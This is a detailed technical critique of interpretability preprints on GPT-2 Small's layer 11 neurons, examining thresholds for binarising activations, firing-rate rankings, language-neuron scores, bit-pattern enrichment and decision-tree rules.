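The same table raises a problem for the switch account. Balogh writes that neurons operate in a "near-binary regime" for most tokens. But the consensus neurons' average firing rate drops from 74.5% to 23.4% when the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.0, so a consensus neuron's activation lies between those two values in about 51% of cases. In those cases its pre-activation is between 0.18 and 1.14, where GELU passes 57% to 87% of the input (calculated from the GELU formula). These neurons are therefore partly on about half the time, and their typical activation is around 0.5.

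N2123 is closer to a switch. It is at or below 0.1 on 88.7% of tokens, between 0.1 and 1.0 on 5.1%, and above 1.0 on 6.2%. The neurons' distributions differ so much that a single threshold for all of them is hard to justify. A threshold near 1.0 may separate N2123's strong activations from its weak ones, but it falls in the upper part of the consensus neurons' normal range. Anyone repeating the analysis should plot each neuron's pre-activations and choose its threshold before looking at how that neuron relates to the others.

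### Why the preprints disagree about N2123

The two firing rates for N2123 come from WikiText-103 samples of similar size, 499,712 tokens in March and 512,000 in April. Random variation between samples this large can't explain the difference between 11.3% and 70.9%. A lower positive threshold can't explain it either, since even a threshold of 0.01 gives only 13.1%.

The absolute value could account for the gap if about 60% of tokens had a pre-activation between −1.5 and −0.25, where the April rule counts the neuron as on and the March rule doesn't. That is quite plausible for a neuron that is usually off. If the pre-activations followed a normal distribution with mean −0.7 and standard deviation 0.72, the neuron would count as on for about 11% of tokens under the March rule and 71% under the April rule. The real distribution must have a longer upper tail, because with this normal distribution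 the activation would exceed 1.0 on fewer than 1% of tokens.

The consensus neurons support the same explanation. Balogh doesn't list all seven rates for March, but they can be calculated from his counts of how often each neuron fires together with N2123.

| Neuron | March rate, GELU above 0.1 (arithmetic) | April rate, absolute GELU above 0.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 78.3% | 88.4% | 10.1 |
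| N2361 | 72.1% | 84.1% | 12.0 |
| N2460 | 79.0% | 86.0% | 7.0 |
| N2928 | 87.2% | 91.4% | 4.2 |
| N1831 | 69.3% | 81.0% | 11.7 |
| N1245 | 79.1% | 85.5% | 6.4 |
| N2600 | 56.8% | 79.2% | 22.4 |

Every rate is higher in April, as expected if the April rule only adds tokens. The April average of 85% is also above the 79.2% that the consensus neurons reach at the lowest threshold tested in March.

The same change could explain why level 0 makes up 2.3% of tokens in one preprint and 0.1% in the other. At level 0, all seven neurons are off. Under the absolute rule, a token leaves that level if any of the seven has a pre-activation between −1.5 and −0.25. To reduce 2.3% to 0.1%, about 96% of the tokens originally at level 0 would have to leave it. If the seven neurons were independent, each would need only a 36% chance of being in that band, since 1 − 0.64^7 ≈ 0.96.

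It would also help explain the conflicting descriptions of these tokens. On the same text, every token at level 0 by the absolute rule is also at level 0 by the ordinary rule. The April set would then be a small and unusual part of the March set, so paragraph breaks and rare subwords could be prominent in it even if function words dominate the March set.

The April description of N2123's activations still doesn't fit. Balogh reports two modes, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. Negative pre-activations can't produce the mode near 0.3, because their GELU activations never exceed 0.17 in absolute value. If most tokens had activations around +0.3, the March rule would also have counted them as on, but only 3.4% of tokens in the March data have an activation between 0.1 and 0.5. The tokens counted only because of the absolute value should instead cluster just below 0.17.

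The other figure is the share of tokens above the April cut of 1.0, which Balogh gives as 11.3%. The March table has 6.2% at that threshold. Taking the absolute value makes no difference there, so the two shares should nearly match. The April figure is the same as the March rate at a threshold of 0.1, so someone may have carried the old number over to the new definition. The two samples could also contain different passages, or the code could record a different quantity. We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right.

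Balogh says the threshold is at the minimum density between the modes and that results are robust for thresholds from 0.7 to 1.5. The appendix he cites for this lists thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and only 1.0 is in that range. The appendix shows that some structure survives across a wide range of thresholds, but not that the results are stable around the chosen one.

Using the absolute value can hide the relationship that the routing account depends on. The March counts imply that the consensus neurons fire between 0.22 and 0.71 times as often when N2123 is on as they do overall. In the April enrichment table, which uses the absolute rule, the ratio for five of the seven is between 0.96 and 1.01, so by that measure those five have almost no relation to N2123. This is probably because the absolute rule counts moderately negative neurons as on, which combines states that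 are distinct in the routing account.

Both preprints link to code, in repositories named discrete-charm-mlp and transparent-gpt2. The relevant lines are those that turn activations into bits and those that show where in the layer the code records N2123. The model's weights are public, so a single run can also resolve the conflict without that code. The run would record the pre-activation of unit 2123 in layer 11 on about 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103 and count how many values are above 0.18, how many are between −1.5 and −0.25, and how many are above 1.14. If the absolute value explains the gap and the March figures are correct, the shares should be about 11%, 60% and 6%, and the histogram of absolute activations should have a peak near 0.17 and no large one near 0.3.

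Until someone does this, the March rule is the better basis for reading on/off patterns. It has a simple relation to the pre-activation, and its firing rates agree with the published counts of consensus levels. For example, going by the number of tokens at each level, the seven neurons fire on an average of 74.5% of tokens, the same rate as in the threshold table.

### What a bit leaves out

Even a well-chosen threshold discards how strongly a neuron fires, and the size of that loss depends on how often the neuron is on. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron is on half the time, and the on/off bit explains 47% of the variance in its activation. If the mean is 1 instead, the neuron is on 84% of the time and the bit explains only 29%. The bit is a poorer summary of usually-on neurons because most of the variation in their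 activation happens while they are on.

Balogh tested what this loss means for predicting the layer's behaviour. He took eight neurons from layer 11 and used either their bits or their full activations to predict two things about each token:

| Target | Bits | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the nonlinear residual is in the top 25% (accuracy) | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Size of the layer's output (R²) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

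Always answering "not in the top 25%" would be right for 75% of tokens. Predicting from the bits improves on that by 4.2 percentage points, and predicting from the full activations improves on it by 3.8. He concludes that binarising loses essentially nothing about the routing decision, but the two perform about equally well because neither is much use for predicting which tokens have large residuals.

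Bits also can't contain more information than the activations they are computed from, so the slightly lower accuracy of the full activations must be due to the classifier or noise. Balogh used logistic regression, which gives each activation a single weight and so has trouble using a sharp change at 0.1. A fairer comparison would use a more flexible classifier for both versions, such as a set of decision trees, which can recover the bits from the activations if they are useful. AUC would also be more informative than accuracy, since one class is three times as large as the other.

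The choice of neurons makes the result harder to interpret. Balogh picked the eight whose firing rates differ most between the "barely nonlinear" and "linear-default" groups. That choice favours bits, because a firing rate is the average of a neuron's on/off bit. The classifier also has to split the tokens differently, separating the top from the lower 75%, which contains both of those groups. The eight include only one consensus neuron, N2600, and leave out N2123, so the experiment doesn't measure what is lost by binarising the neurons central to the routing account.

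The bits explain 22% of the variance in output size and the full activations explain 36%, so binarising discards almost two-fifths of what a linear fit can predict from these eight neurons. Balogh accepts this and describes the layer as binary routing of continuous signals, in which the bits determine whether a token needs nonlinear processing and the magnitudes determine how much. The R² figures support the claim about magnitudes, but the accuracy figures are too close to the baseline to support the claim about bits.

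Neither prediction shows whether the model would still work if these activations were reduced to bits. A direct test would replace each chosen neuron's activation with one of two constants, its average when on or its average when off, and measure the change in next-token loss. The baseline would use each neuron's overall average instead. If using two constants removes most of the increase in loss caused by using one, the bits carry most of what the rest of the model uses from those neurons.

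In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) took this idea further by training small networks whose features are 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Some were sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Others were transcoders, which use the same design to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. These networks can adjust their weights to the binary restriction during training, whereas Balogh's method rounds the neurons of a finished model.

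One reason for the attempt was that many ordinary features have a clear meaning only when strongly active. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, that fires on documentation text in Python code in the top 70% of its activation range. Lower in the range, it fires in many unrelated contexts. Treating such a feature as on or off would give those contexts the same weight as the documentation text. Geva and colleagues' neuron labels carry the same risk.

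To score the features, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each one from examples, then use the explanation to judge which other passages activated it. On average, the binary transcoders' features scored at least as well as those of continuous transcoders. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the original activations less accurately and raised next-token loss more when put into the model. They also developed features that fired very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the matching continuous transcoder fired on more than 10%. Most of these frequent features were hard to interpret, and weighting the scores by firing frequency removed the binary transcoders' advantage.

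The binary transcoders' one practical strength was in identifying given concepts from a few features, where they scored higher than the continuous ones in three of the four layers tested. Even so, Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary coding for most purposes. They suspect that the information usually held in weak activations moved into the features that activate often, and that forcing values to be 0 or 1 therefore moved the uninterpretable part without removing it.

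Those results give a reason to be careful with GPT-2's consensus neurons, which are on for 57% to 87% of tokens. A label for such a neuron has to describe most of the text in the sample, and the minority of tokens on which the neuron is off may be easier to describe. The results come from trained features, though, so they can't show that the consensus neurons are uninterpretable.

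## Finding the neurons whose firing shifts most

With the tokens in groups and a threshold in place, ranking the neurons takes one subtraction for each. If p_i(A) is the share of tokens in group A on which neuron i fires, and p_i(B) is the same share in group B, the firing-rate shift is

Δ_i = p_i(A) − p_i(B)

The procedure computes Δ_i for all 3,072 neurons in a layer, sorts them by absolute value and keeps the top k. Because of the absolute value, the list can include neurons that switch off in group A as well as neurons that switch on.

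For layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, Balogh compared the 5% of tokens with the largest nonlinear residuals (group A) with the 25% with the smallest (group B). The last column gives each neuron's firing rate on all other tokens, calculated from its overall rate.

| Neuron | Bottom 25% | Top 5% | Shift in points | Other 70% (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | +80.3 | 10% |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | −73.0 | 75% |
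| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | −70.6 | 68% |
| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | −66.3 | 81% |
| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | −64.2 | 95% |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | −62.2 | 69% |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | −61.5 | 82% |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | −58.6 | 53% |

N2123, the exception neuron, almost never fires on the most linear tokens but fires on four-fifths of the least linear ones. The seven consensus neurons do the reverse.

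A neuron can fire on most tokens in a small group and still do most of its firing outside that group. N2123 fires on about 20,000 of the 25,000 tokens in the top 5%, but on about 56,000 tokens altogether. A token on which it fires therefore has about a 36% chance of being in the top 5%, which is about seven times the base rate.

The rates also don't always change steadily between the two extremes, so comparing only the extremes can miss a rise in the middle. N2928, for example, fires on 80% of the most linear tokens, 95% of the tokens in between and 16% of the least linear ones.

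### A different contrast gives different neurons

Balogh also compared the "barely nonlinear" tokens with the same bottom 25%. This contrast gave him the eight neurons he used to compare bits with full activations: N458, N2600, N2032, N2821, N1010, N3, N309 and N1829. Only N2600 is on both lists. N2821 fires more often on the barely nonlinear tokens, and the other seven fire less often.

For N2928, the published numbers show that the direction of the shift also changes. Even if it fired on every token outside the three groups, it would have to fire on about 81% of barely nonlinear tokens to reach its overall rate of 87%. So its rate on those tokens is at least slightly higher than the 80.4% on linear ones, while its rate on the top 5% is 64 points lower.

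"The layer's most discriminative neurons" therefore means little until the researcher names the two groups being compared. In GPT-2 Small, the account of one exception neuron and seven consensus neurons comes from the first contrast, while the bit patterns that Balogh translates into rules come from the second. Evidence about one set of eight neurons doesn't automatically apply to the other.

In April, Balogh gave a different account of how he chose the consensus neurons. He said he picked neurons that fire on more than 75% of tokens, are over ten times more enriched in one token class than in another, and have output vectors with a cosine above 0.4 to the layer's mean output at high-consensus positions. N2361, N1831 and N2600 fail the first criterion at the March firing rates, but all seven neurons pass it under the April firing rule. The third criterion can't have produced the original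 list, because computing a consensus level requires already having chosen the consensus neurons. He reports that the criteria recover all seven on the April data, but other neurons may also qualify.

The April preprint also selects some neurons without any contrast. It sorts neurons into tiers by how often they fire on tokens where N2123 is strongly active. Its five "Core" neurons, which include N2123, fire on 90–100% of those tokens. The enrichment table doesn't list the other four individually, and it gives a range of 0.96 to 1.01 times their overall rates for unlisted neurons. That would mean the four fire on roughly 90% or more of all tokens. Neurons like these would pass a test of firing rate in almost any group, which is why the procedure needs the subtraction.

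### Scores that use the strength of firing

The firing-rate shift depends only on whether each activation is above the threshold. Several other scores use the activation's value, and each detects something slightly different.

The mean difference is the average activation in group A minus the average in group B. It detects neurons that fire more often or more strongly, but it tends to be larger for neurons with large activations in general. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation over all prompts. Neurons with negative scores, which respond more to unrelated prompts than to the target task, become candidates for removal.

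AUC, which Balogh used to score his gates, can also compare a neuron's activations in groups A and B, with ties counted as half. It detects a consistent ordering and needs no threshold. For on/off bits, it equals 0.5 + Δ/2, so ranking by |Δ| is the same as ranking by how far the bit's AUC is from 0.5. The bit for N2123 has an AUC of 0.90 in the first contrast (arithmetic). *SGM* (2025) uses AUC to find neurons associated with toxicity in multimodal models, scoring each neuron by its peak activation on an example. The choice of ranking measure may not matter much for that purpose, since in *Whispering Experts* (2024), AUC and average precision, another measure of ranking quality, gave similar results for choosing toxicity neurons in MPT-7B.

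The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions. With M as an equal mixture of the two groups' distributions and H as entropy, it is

JS = H(M) − ½H(A) − ½H(B)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a neuron's activation distributions in two groups is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) proves that, if the groups are weighted by their shares of the data, the divergence equals the mutual information between activation and group membership. It therefore detects any difference in shape, but it has no sign, so it can't show which group activates the neuron more. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) makes the same objection to the related Kullback-Leibler divergence and adds that it is hard to estimate for irregular continuous distributions.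 Sorting activations into bins makes the estimate easier, but the result then depends on the bins instead of on a threshold.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one group's activations would have to move to match the other group's distribution, so it depends on the neuron's scale. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) uses the term "Wasserstein neurons" for neurons whose standardised pre-activations are far from a normal distribution, a definition that doesn't involve comparing groups of tokens.

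A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts the group from at most k neurons. With k = 1, you can fit a separate logistic regression to every neuron and keep the one with the best fit, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does. With larger k, you can look for neurons that predict the group well in combination.

Two made-up neurons show how much the choice can matter. Neuron P has an activation of 0 on half the tokens in each group. On the other half, its activation is 0.5 in group B and 2.5 in group A. Neuron Q always has an activation of 1 in group B. In group A, its activation is 0.5 on half the tokens and 1.5 on the rest.

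| Score | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate in A and B (threshold 0.1) | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Firing-rate shift | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of a one-neuron logistic probe | 75% | 50% |

The firing-rate shift misses both neurons. P's activations differ fivefold in strength between the groups, and every other score in the table detects this. For Q, some of group A's activations are weaker than group B's and others are stronger, so the mean, AUC and logistic probe also miss the difference. Only the two measures that compare whole distributions detect it. A threshold of 1.0 would give P a shift of 50 points, so repeating the ranking at several thresholds can find neurons like P with little extra computation.

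Ranking neurons by firing-rate shift also gives equal differences equal weight. A neuron that goes from firing 1% of the time to 11% has the same shift as one that goes from 45% to 55%, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the first neuron's on/off bit works out to about five times as large. The ranking can therefore miss specialised neurons that rarely fire.

These scores don't measure what a neuron adds to the residual stream. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) ranks neurons by |a_i| · ‖u_i‖, the length of the vector each one adds. A neuron with a large firing-rate shift but a short output vector would rank low on this score. A long vector doesn't prove that a neuron is important, since later processing may not use it. But reporting both the firing-rate shift and the vector length would show whether a ranking consists mainly of neurons that add very little.

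### Language-specific neurons

The most common selection of this kind in recent work looks for neurons that respond to particular languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which handles many groups at once. For each neuron, p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and

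LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A low score means that the neuron fires mostly on text in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language through each model and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

With two groups, LAPE can be at most 0.69. For the rates in the layer 11 table, it is 0.03 for N2123 and 0.45 to 0.51 for the consensus neurons (arithmetic). LAPE would easily find N2123, the exception neuron, but would rate the consensus neurons as fairly unspecific, even though their firing rates shift by 59 to 73 points. Because it selects neurons that are off almost everywhere, it is a poor way to find neurons that are informative when they don't fire.

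LAPE also depends only on the ratios between rates, so a neuron that fires on one token in a million, always in French, gets a perfect score of 0. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for requiring a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues set their minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 51.5% in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

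Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons. English had 836, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. They suspect that the model needs fewer specialised neurons for English because English dominates its training data. The score could also lower the English count, since neurons that process English but also fire on other languages have high entropy and so are not selected.

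Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. So selecting neurons by firing rate can find ones that matter to the output. Switching off the Chinese neurons also lowered the rating for Japanese answers, from 2.86 to 2.31. About a quarter of the neurons selected for the two languages overlapped, perhaps because the languages share characters.

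Later studies differ in the details of the selection. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps the neurons with the lowest scores, with a cutoff that varies from 1% to 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes that a neuron's score depends on which other languages are in the comparison. It instead proposes counting how often an activation exceeds the 90th percentile, which removes that dependence.

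Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to English and eleven programming languages. The minimum firing rate was 53.1% in CodeLlama 7B and 55.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, and they selected about 400 neurons per language. They report that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. For languages such as C# and Java, which the models represent much like several others, they had trouble finding neurons they could remove without harming performance on the other languages. Similar groups tend to share neurons, and a percentile cut selects a fixed share of neurons even if none is specific to one group.

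Using full distributions instead of on/off rates also considerably changes which neurons are selected. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with LAPE layer by layer. In the first six layers of one model, LAPE selects 199 neurons and the comparison set has 143, but only 45 are in both (totals calculated from the published counts). Both methods still find most of their neurons in the early and late layers, so they agree more on the layers than on the individual neurons.

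Selection can be much cleaner when the task defines the groups. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 to track which of 60 states results from a series of operations. There are 3,600 combinations of a previous state and an operation, and 60 of them lead to each state. They matched 90.0% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last layer fired on all the combinations that lead to one state and on no others. A random set of 60 combinations would share only one with any given state on average (60 × 60 / 3,600). Natural text has no comparable predefined groups, and groups made by cutting a residual at a percentile are much less distinct.

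### How the ranking can mislead

Some neurons will be at the top of the list even if none responds to the groups. The standard error of a shift between groups of n_A and n_B independent tokens, for a neuron that fires at rate p in both, is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

With 25,000 and 125,000 tokens and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points. The largest of 3,072 chance shifts would typically be about 3.7 standard errors, or 1.3 points. With 50 tokens per group, the largest would be about 37 points. The shifts in the layer 11 table are therefore far too large to be selection noise, but a similar table from a few dozen prompts could be entirely noise.

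However, tokens from the same document are not independent. An article about a football season repeats the same names and constructions, so its hundredth token adds less information than its first. The March sample has 488 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Even if each sequence counted as a single observation in each group, the largest shift due to chance would be about 12 points (arithmetic), well below the smallest shift in the table. For smaller shifts, the remedy is to select neurons on half of the documents and report their shifts on the other half. Splitting tokens at random isn't enough, because neighbouring tokens would end up in both halves.

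Testing each neuron at the usual 5% level would produce about 154 false positives among 3,072 unresponsive neurons. In the April preprint, Balogh uses the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 3,072. This accounts for the number of comparisons, but not for dependence between tokens or the size of the effect. For example, N1602 fires on 22.7% of all tokens and 24.4% of those where N2123 is strongly active, a ratio of 1.08. The preprint reports a p-value below 10^−300 for this difference, but recalculating from the published rates and sample size gives a value nearer 10^−25, even if all tokens are independent. Either value easily passes the corrected threshold, yet knowing that N1602 is on barely helps predict whether N2123 is strongly active.

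Shuffling the group labels accounts more directly for the number of comparisons. The researcher reruns the full ranking on shuffled labels many times and records the largest shift each time, which shows how large the top neuron's shift can be by chance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses a similar baseline for protein language models. It replaces the tokens for each concept with randomly sampled ones and records the highest AUC that each neuron reaches across the concepts.

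Word frequency is harder to deal with because it produces real differences that hold up on new text. Suppose "the" makes up 40% of group A and 5% of group B, and a neuron fires on 90% of occurrences of "the" and 10% of other tokens in both groups. It will fire on 42% of tokens in group A and 14% in group B. That 28-point shift comes entirely from the mix of words, and the neuron's firing doesn't distinguish a "the" that needs the nonlinearity from one that doesn't. Comparing the groups within each token type, then averaging the differences across types, would remove this shift.

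Language neurons raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that models encode writing systems more than grammar. Russian and English text differ in both, so comparing them doesn't separate the two. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) gives a model the same text with and without a demographic persona, then looks for neurons that are among the most active only with the persona. This removes most differences in the input's vocabulary, but the model's responses can still use different words.

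Ranking neurons one at a time also tends to fill the list with near-duplicates. Suppose group A is 60% function words and 40% paragraph breaks, and group B contains neither. Two neurons fire on all the function words and a third fires on all the paragraph breaks. Their shifts are 60, 60 and 40 points, so the top two are duplicates, and both miss the 40% of group A that is paragraph breaks. The first and third neurons together would identify every token in the group. The layer 11 table may have a similar problem, since seven of its eight neurons fire less on the same group. According to Balogh, six of those seven also have similar output vectors, with cosines of 0.52 to 0.73 between them.

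A sparse probe that uses more than one neuron (k > 1) can avoid duplicates because it evaluates the neurons together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compares several one-at-a-time rankings, including the mean difference and mutual information, with a method that searches for the best set of k neurons. It scores all the methods on data not used for selection. A simpler version of the search adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves held-out accuracy when combined with those already chosen.

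Even when a selected set of k neurons works well, a random set may work nearly as well. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual hallucinations from feedforward neurons, compared its selected sets with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On the TriviaQA question set, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size from 4 to 256. In other comparisons, the advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and random sets were often competitive. Information about a group can be spread across so many neurons that the top-ranked ones are only slightly better than many others.

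## Reading bit patterns as rules

Once eight neurons and a threshold are chosen, each token gets a string of eight bits, one per neuron. Balogh builds these strings for layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, using the neurons that best separate barely nonlinear tokens from linear-default ones. The bits follow the order N458, N2600, N2032, N2821, N1010, N3, N309 and N1829. If only N2600 and N2821 fire on a token, its pattern is 01010000.

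He then measures how much more common each pattern is in one group than in the other:

enrichment = (share of barely nonlinear tokens with the pattern) ÷ (share of linear-default tokens with the pattern)

A pattern that occurs on 2% of the first group and 0.1% of the second is 20 times enriched. The last step is to look at the tokens with an enriched pattern, name what they seem to have in common, and write the result as an IF-THEN rule. Balogh prints three of these rules:

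| Pattern | Neurons on | Enrichment | Example tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00010000 | N2821 | 41.1 | a, and, is, the, s, had | Closed-class function words |
| 01010000 | N2600, N2821 | 13.9 | he, she, She, it, He, had | Subject pronouns and auxiliaries |
| 00010001 | N2821, N1829 | 17.8 | was, and, the, to, his, a | Function words in past-tense narrative |

In the first rule, if N2821 is on and the other seven neurons are off, the layer applies a "function word correction". The IF half is exact because it only restates the bits, but the THEN half is just a name. Balogh doesn't measure what the layer adds to the residual stream for each pattern, so the three "corrections" could be much the same.

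The pseudocode also has an ELSE line, which sends every token without one of these patterns to a "linear default". He marks the code as simplified, but this line is misleading even as a summary, because the layer has no separate linear path and many of the most nonlinear tokens could end up under ELSE.

### High enrichment with low coverage

A pattern's coverage, the share of barely nonlinear tokens that have the pattern, shows how many tokens the rule applies to. Enrichment doesn't show this because it is a ratio.

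In a made-up example, N2821 fires on 20% of linear-default tokens and 40% of barely nonlinear ones. Each of the other seven neurons fires on 60% of linear-default tokens and 40% of barely nonlinear ones. Within each group of tokens, all eight neurons fire independently.

| Pattern | Share of linear-default tokens | Share of barely nonlinear tokens | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00010000 | 0.033% | 1.12% | 34.2 |
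| 01010000 | 0.049% | 0.75% | 15.2 |
| 00010001 | 0.049% | 0.75% | 15.2 |
| 00000000 | 0.131% | 1.68% | 12.8 |

The top pattern is enriched 34-fold but covers only about one in 90 barely nonlinear tokens. The three patterns that match the published rules together cover 2.6% of those tokens, so a program with only those rules would send the other 97.4% to ELSE.

Balogh doesn't report coverage for any of his three patterns, and he leaves the full pattern table to supplementary material. The real coverage could be much higher than in this example, because an enrichment of 41.1 only implies that the pattern occurs on at most 2.4% (1/41.1) of linear-default tokens.

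To measure coverage, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how strongly they indicate each part of speech, then counted how many were needed for at least one to be active on 95% of that category's tokens. A feature that is always active would pass this test, so they also measured how often the same features were active on other categories.

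The equivalent check for a bit pattern is the share of all tokens with that pattern that are barely nonlinear, including those from the 55% of tokens that belong to neither group. These could considerably change the interpretation of 00010000, because "a" and "the" are also among the typical tokens at consensus level 0, where the layer's output is largest, so many tokens with this pattern may be highly nonlinear.

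### The gateway neuron

N2821 is the only one of the eight neurons that fires more often on barely nonlinear tokens. Balogh calls it a gateway because it is on in 19 of the 20 most enriched patterns, and he writes that it controls access to nonlinear correction. A table in the same preprint gives 15 of 20, and he doesn't explain the difference.

Even the higher count is weak evidence of gating. In the made-up example, N2821 is also on in 19 of the 20 most enriched patterns, although no neuron is connected to another. When neurons fire independently within each group, a pattern's enrichment is the product of eight ratios, one for each bit. N2821's ratio is above 1 when it is on, and each of the other seven neurons has a ratio above 1 when it is off, so the product is largest for 00010000, whatever the neurons respond to.

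That is the pattern with the highest published enrichment, and the other two differ from it by one bit each. So the ranking may mostly reflect the firing-rate shifts that Balogh used to select the neurons. A pattern would be more informative if its enrichment were far from the product of the single-neuron ratios, but Balogh doesn't publish the firing rates needed to calculate that product.

He also describes N2821 as off by default, but its bias of +0.27 would on its own give an activation of about 0.16, above the threshold of 0.1. If the neuron is usually off, the rest of its input must usually bring the activation below that threshold.

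### What a decision tree can predict from the bits

A decision tree classifies a token through a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a particular neuron is on. It tests the rules more fully than enrichment does because it has to classify every token. Balogh fitted one tree to predict whether a token needs nonlinear processing, as judged by its residual, and another to predict which fifth of the residual ranking the token falls in.

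| Prediction | Maximum questions per token | Accuracy | Baseline | Baseline errors removed (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 3 | 80.7% | 74.7% | 24% |
| Five classes | 5 | 34.7% | 25.2% | 13% |

The baselines presumably come from always guessing the most common class. With five equal classes, that guess would be right 20% of the time, so the classes seem to have been unequal in the validation data.

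Balogh takes the first result as confirmation that a few binary conditions capture the routing decision well. The bits contain some information about it, but about three-quarters of the baseline's errors remain. The accuracy figure also doesn't show which tokens the tree flags as needing nonlinear processing. The tree could gain six points by flagging 6% of all tokens and being right every time, while missing about three-quarters of the tokens that need it. It could also gain six points by flagging 26% of all tokens and being wrong about 10 of every 26 it flags.

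A more demanding baseline would predict the class from the word alone. If function words tend to have large residuals, a table of each word's average residual might predict the class as well as the tree does. The bits would then add little information beyond the word itself.

### The 27-neuron program

Balogh's April preprint, *Darkness Visible*, presents a larger program for the same layer. It names 27 neurons in four groups:

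| Group | Number of neurons | Firing rate when N2123 is strongly active | Described role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including N2123 | 90–100% | Shift predictions towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries |
| Consensus | 7 | Not used to define the group | Each tracks one property of ordinary text |

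The program first counts how many consensus neurons are on, then checks whether N2123 is strongly active, which Balogh reports for 11.3% of tokens. If it is, the lines for the Core, Differentiator and Specialist neurons apply. Otherwise, according to a comment in the program, the layer does more harm than good at consensus levels of 5 or above, but the model can't skip it. The remaining neurons, about 3,040, contribute in either case. Balogh describes their work as distributed and not individually legible, so the readable part is 0.9% of the layer's neurons.

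No condition uses the consensus count. N2123 alone determines the branch, and the comment under ELSE is written as if N2123 being off meant high consensus. In the March data, however, about 16% of all tokens have a consensus level of 4 or below while N2123 is off (arithmetic), so they would go to the ELSE branch even though its comment doesn't describe them.

The group definitions also conflict with another table in the same preprint, which gives individual firing rates for some of these neurons on tokens where the exception path is active. The Differentiators N584, N2378 and N1602 fire on 8.3%, 7.4% and 24.4% of these tokens, below their group's stated minimum of 35%. N737, a Specialist, fires on 4.9%, below that group's minimum of 14%. Different firing rules may explain the conflict. Balogh writes that he uses the threshold of 0.1 only for the table of individual neurons, but he doesn't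 say which rule he used for the group rates.

Balogh presents the pseudocode as a description of how the layer is organised, not as a literal causal program. This qualification is needed because removing any one of the first three groups of neurons changes perplexity by at most 1.3%. The pseudocode is best understood as a summary of which neurons tend to be active together, with a proposed meaning for each group.

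### How the labels change

Those meanings are the least tested part of the account. Balogh based the March neuron labels on the tokens that activate each neuron most strongly. He did not check them against a part-of-speech tagger, and he cautions readers not to treat them as established facts. A month later, he gave several of the same neurons different labels:

| Neuron | March label | April label | April evidence |
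|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | General punctuation | Clausal continuation | Fires on "and", "but" and "also" within clauses, but not at clause boundaries |
| N2361 | Subordinate clauses | Syntactic elaboration | Fires on "that", "while", "neither" and "fully" |
| N2460 | Content words | Relational embedding | Fires on "an", "into", "per" and "other" in prepositional phrases |
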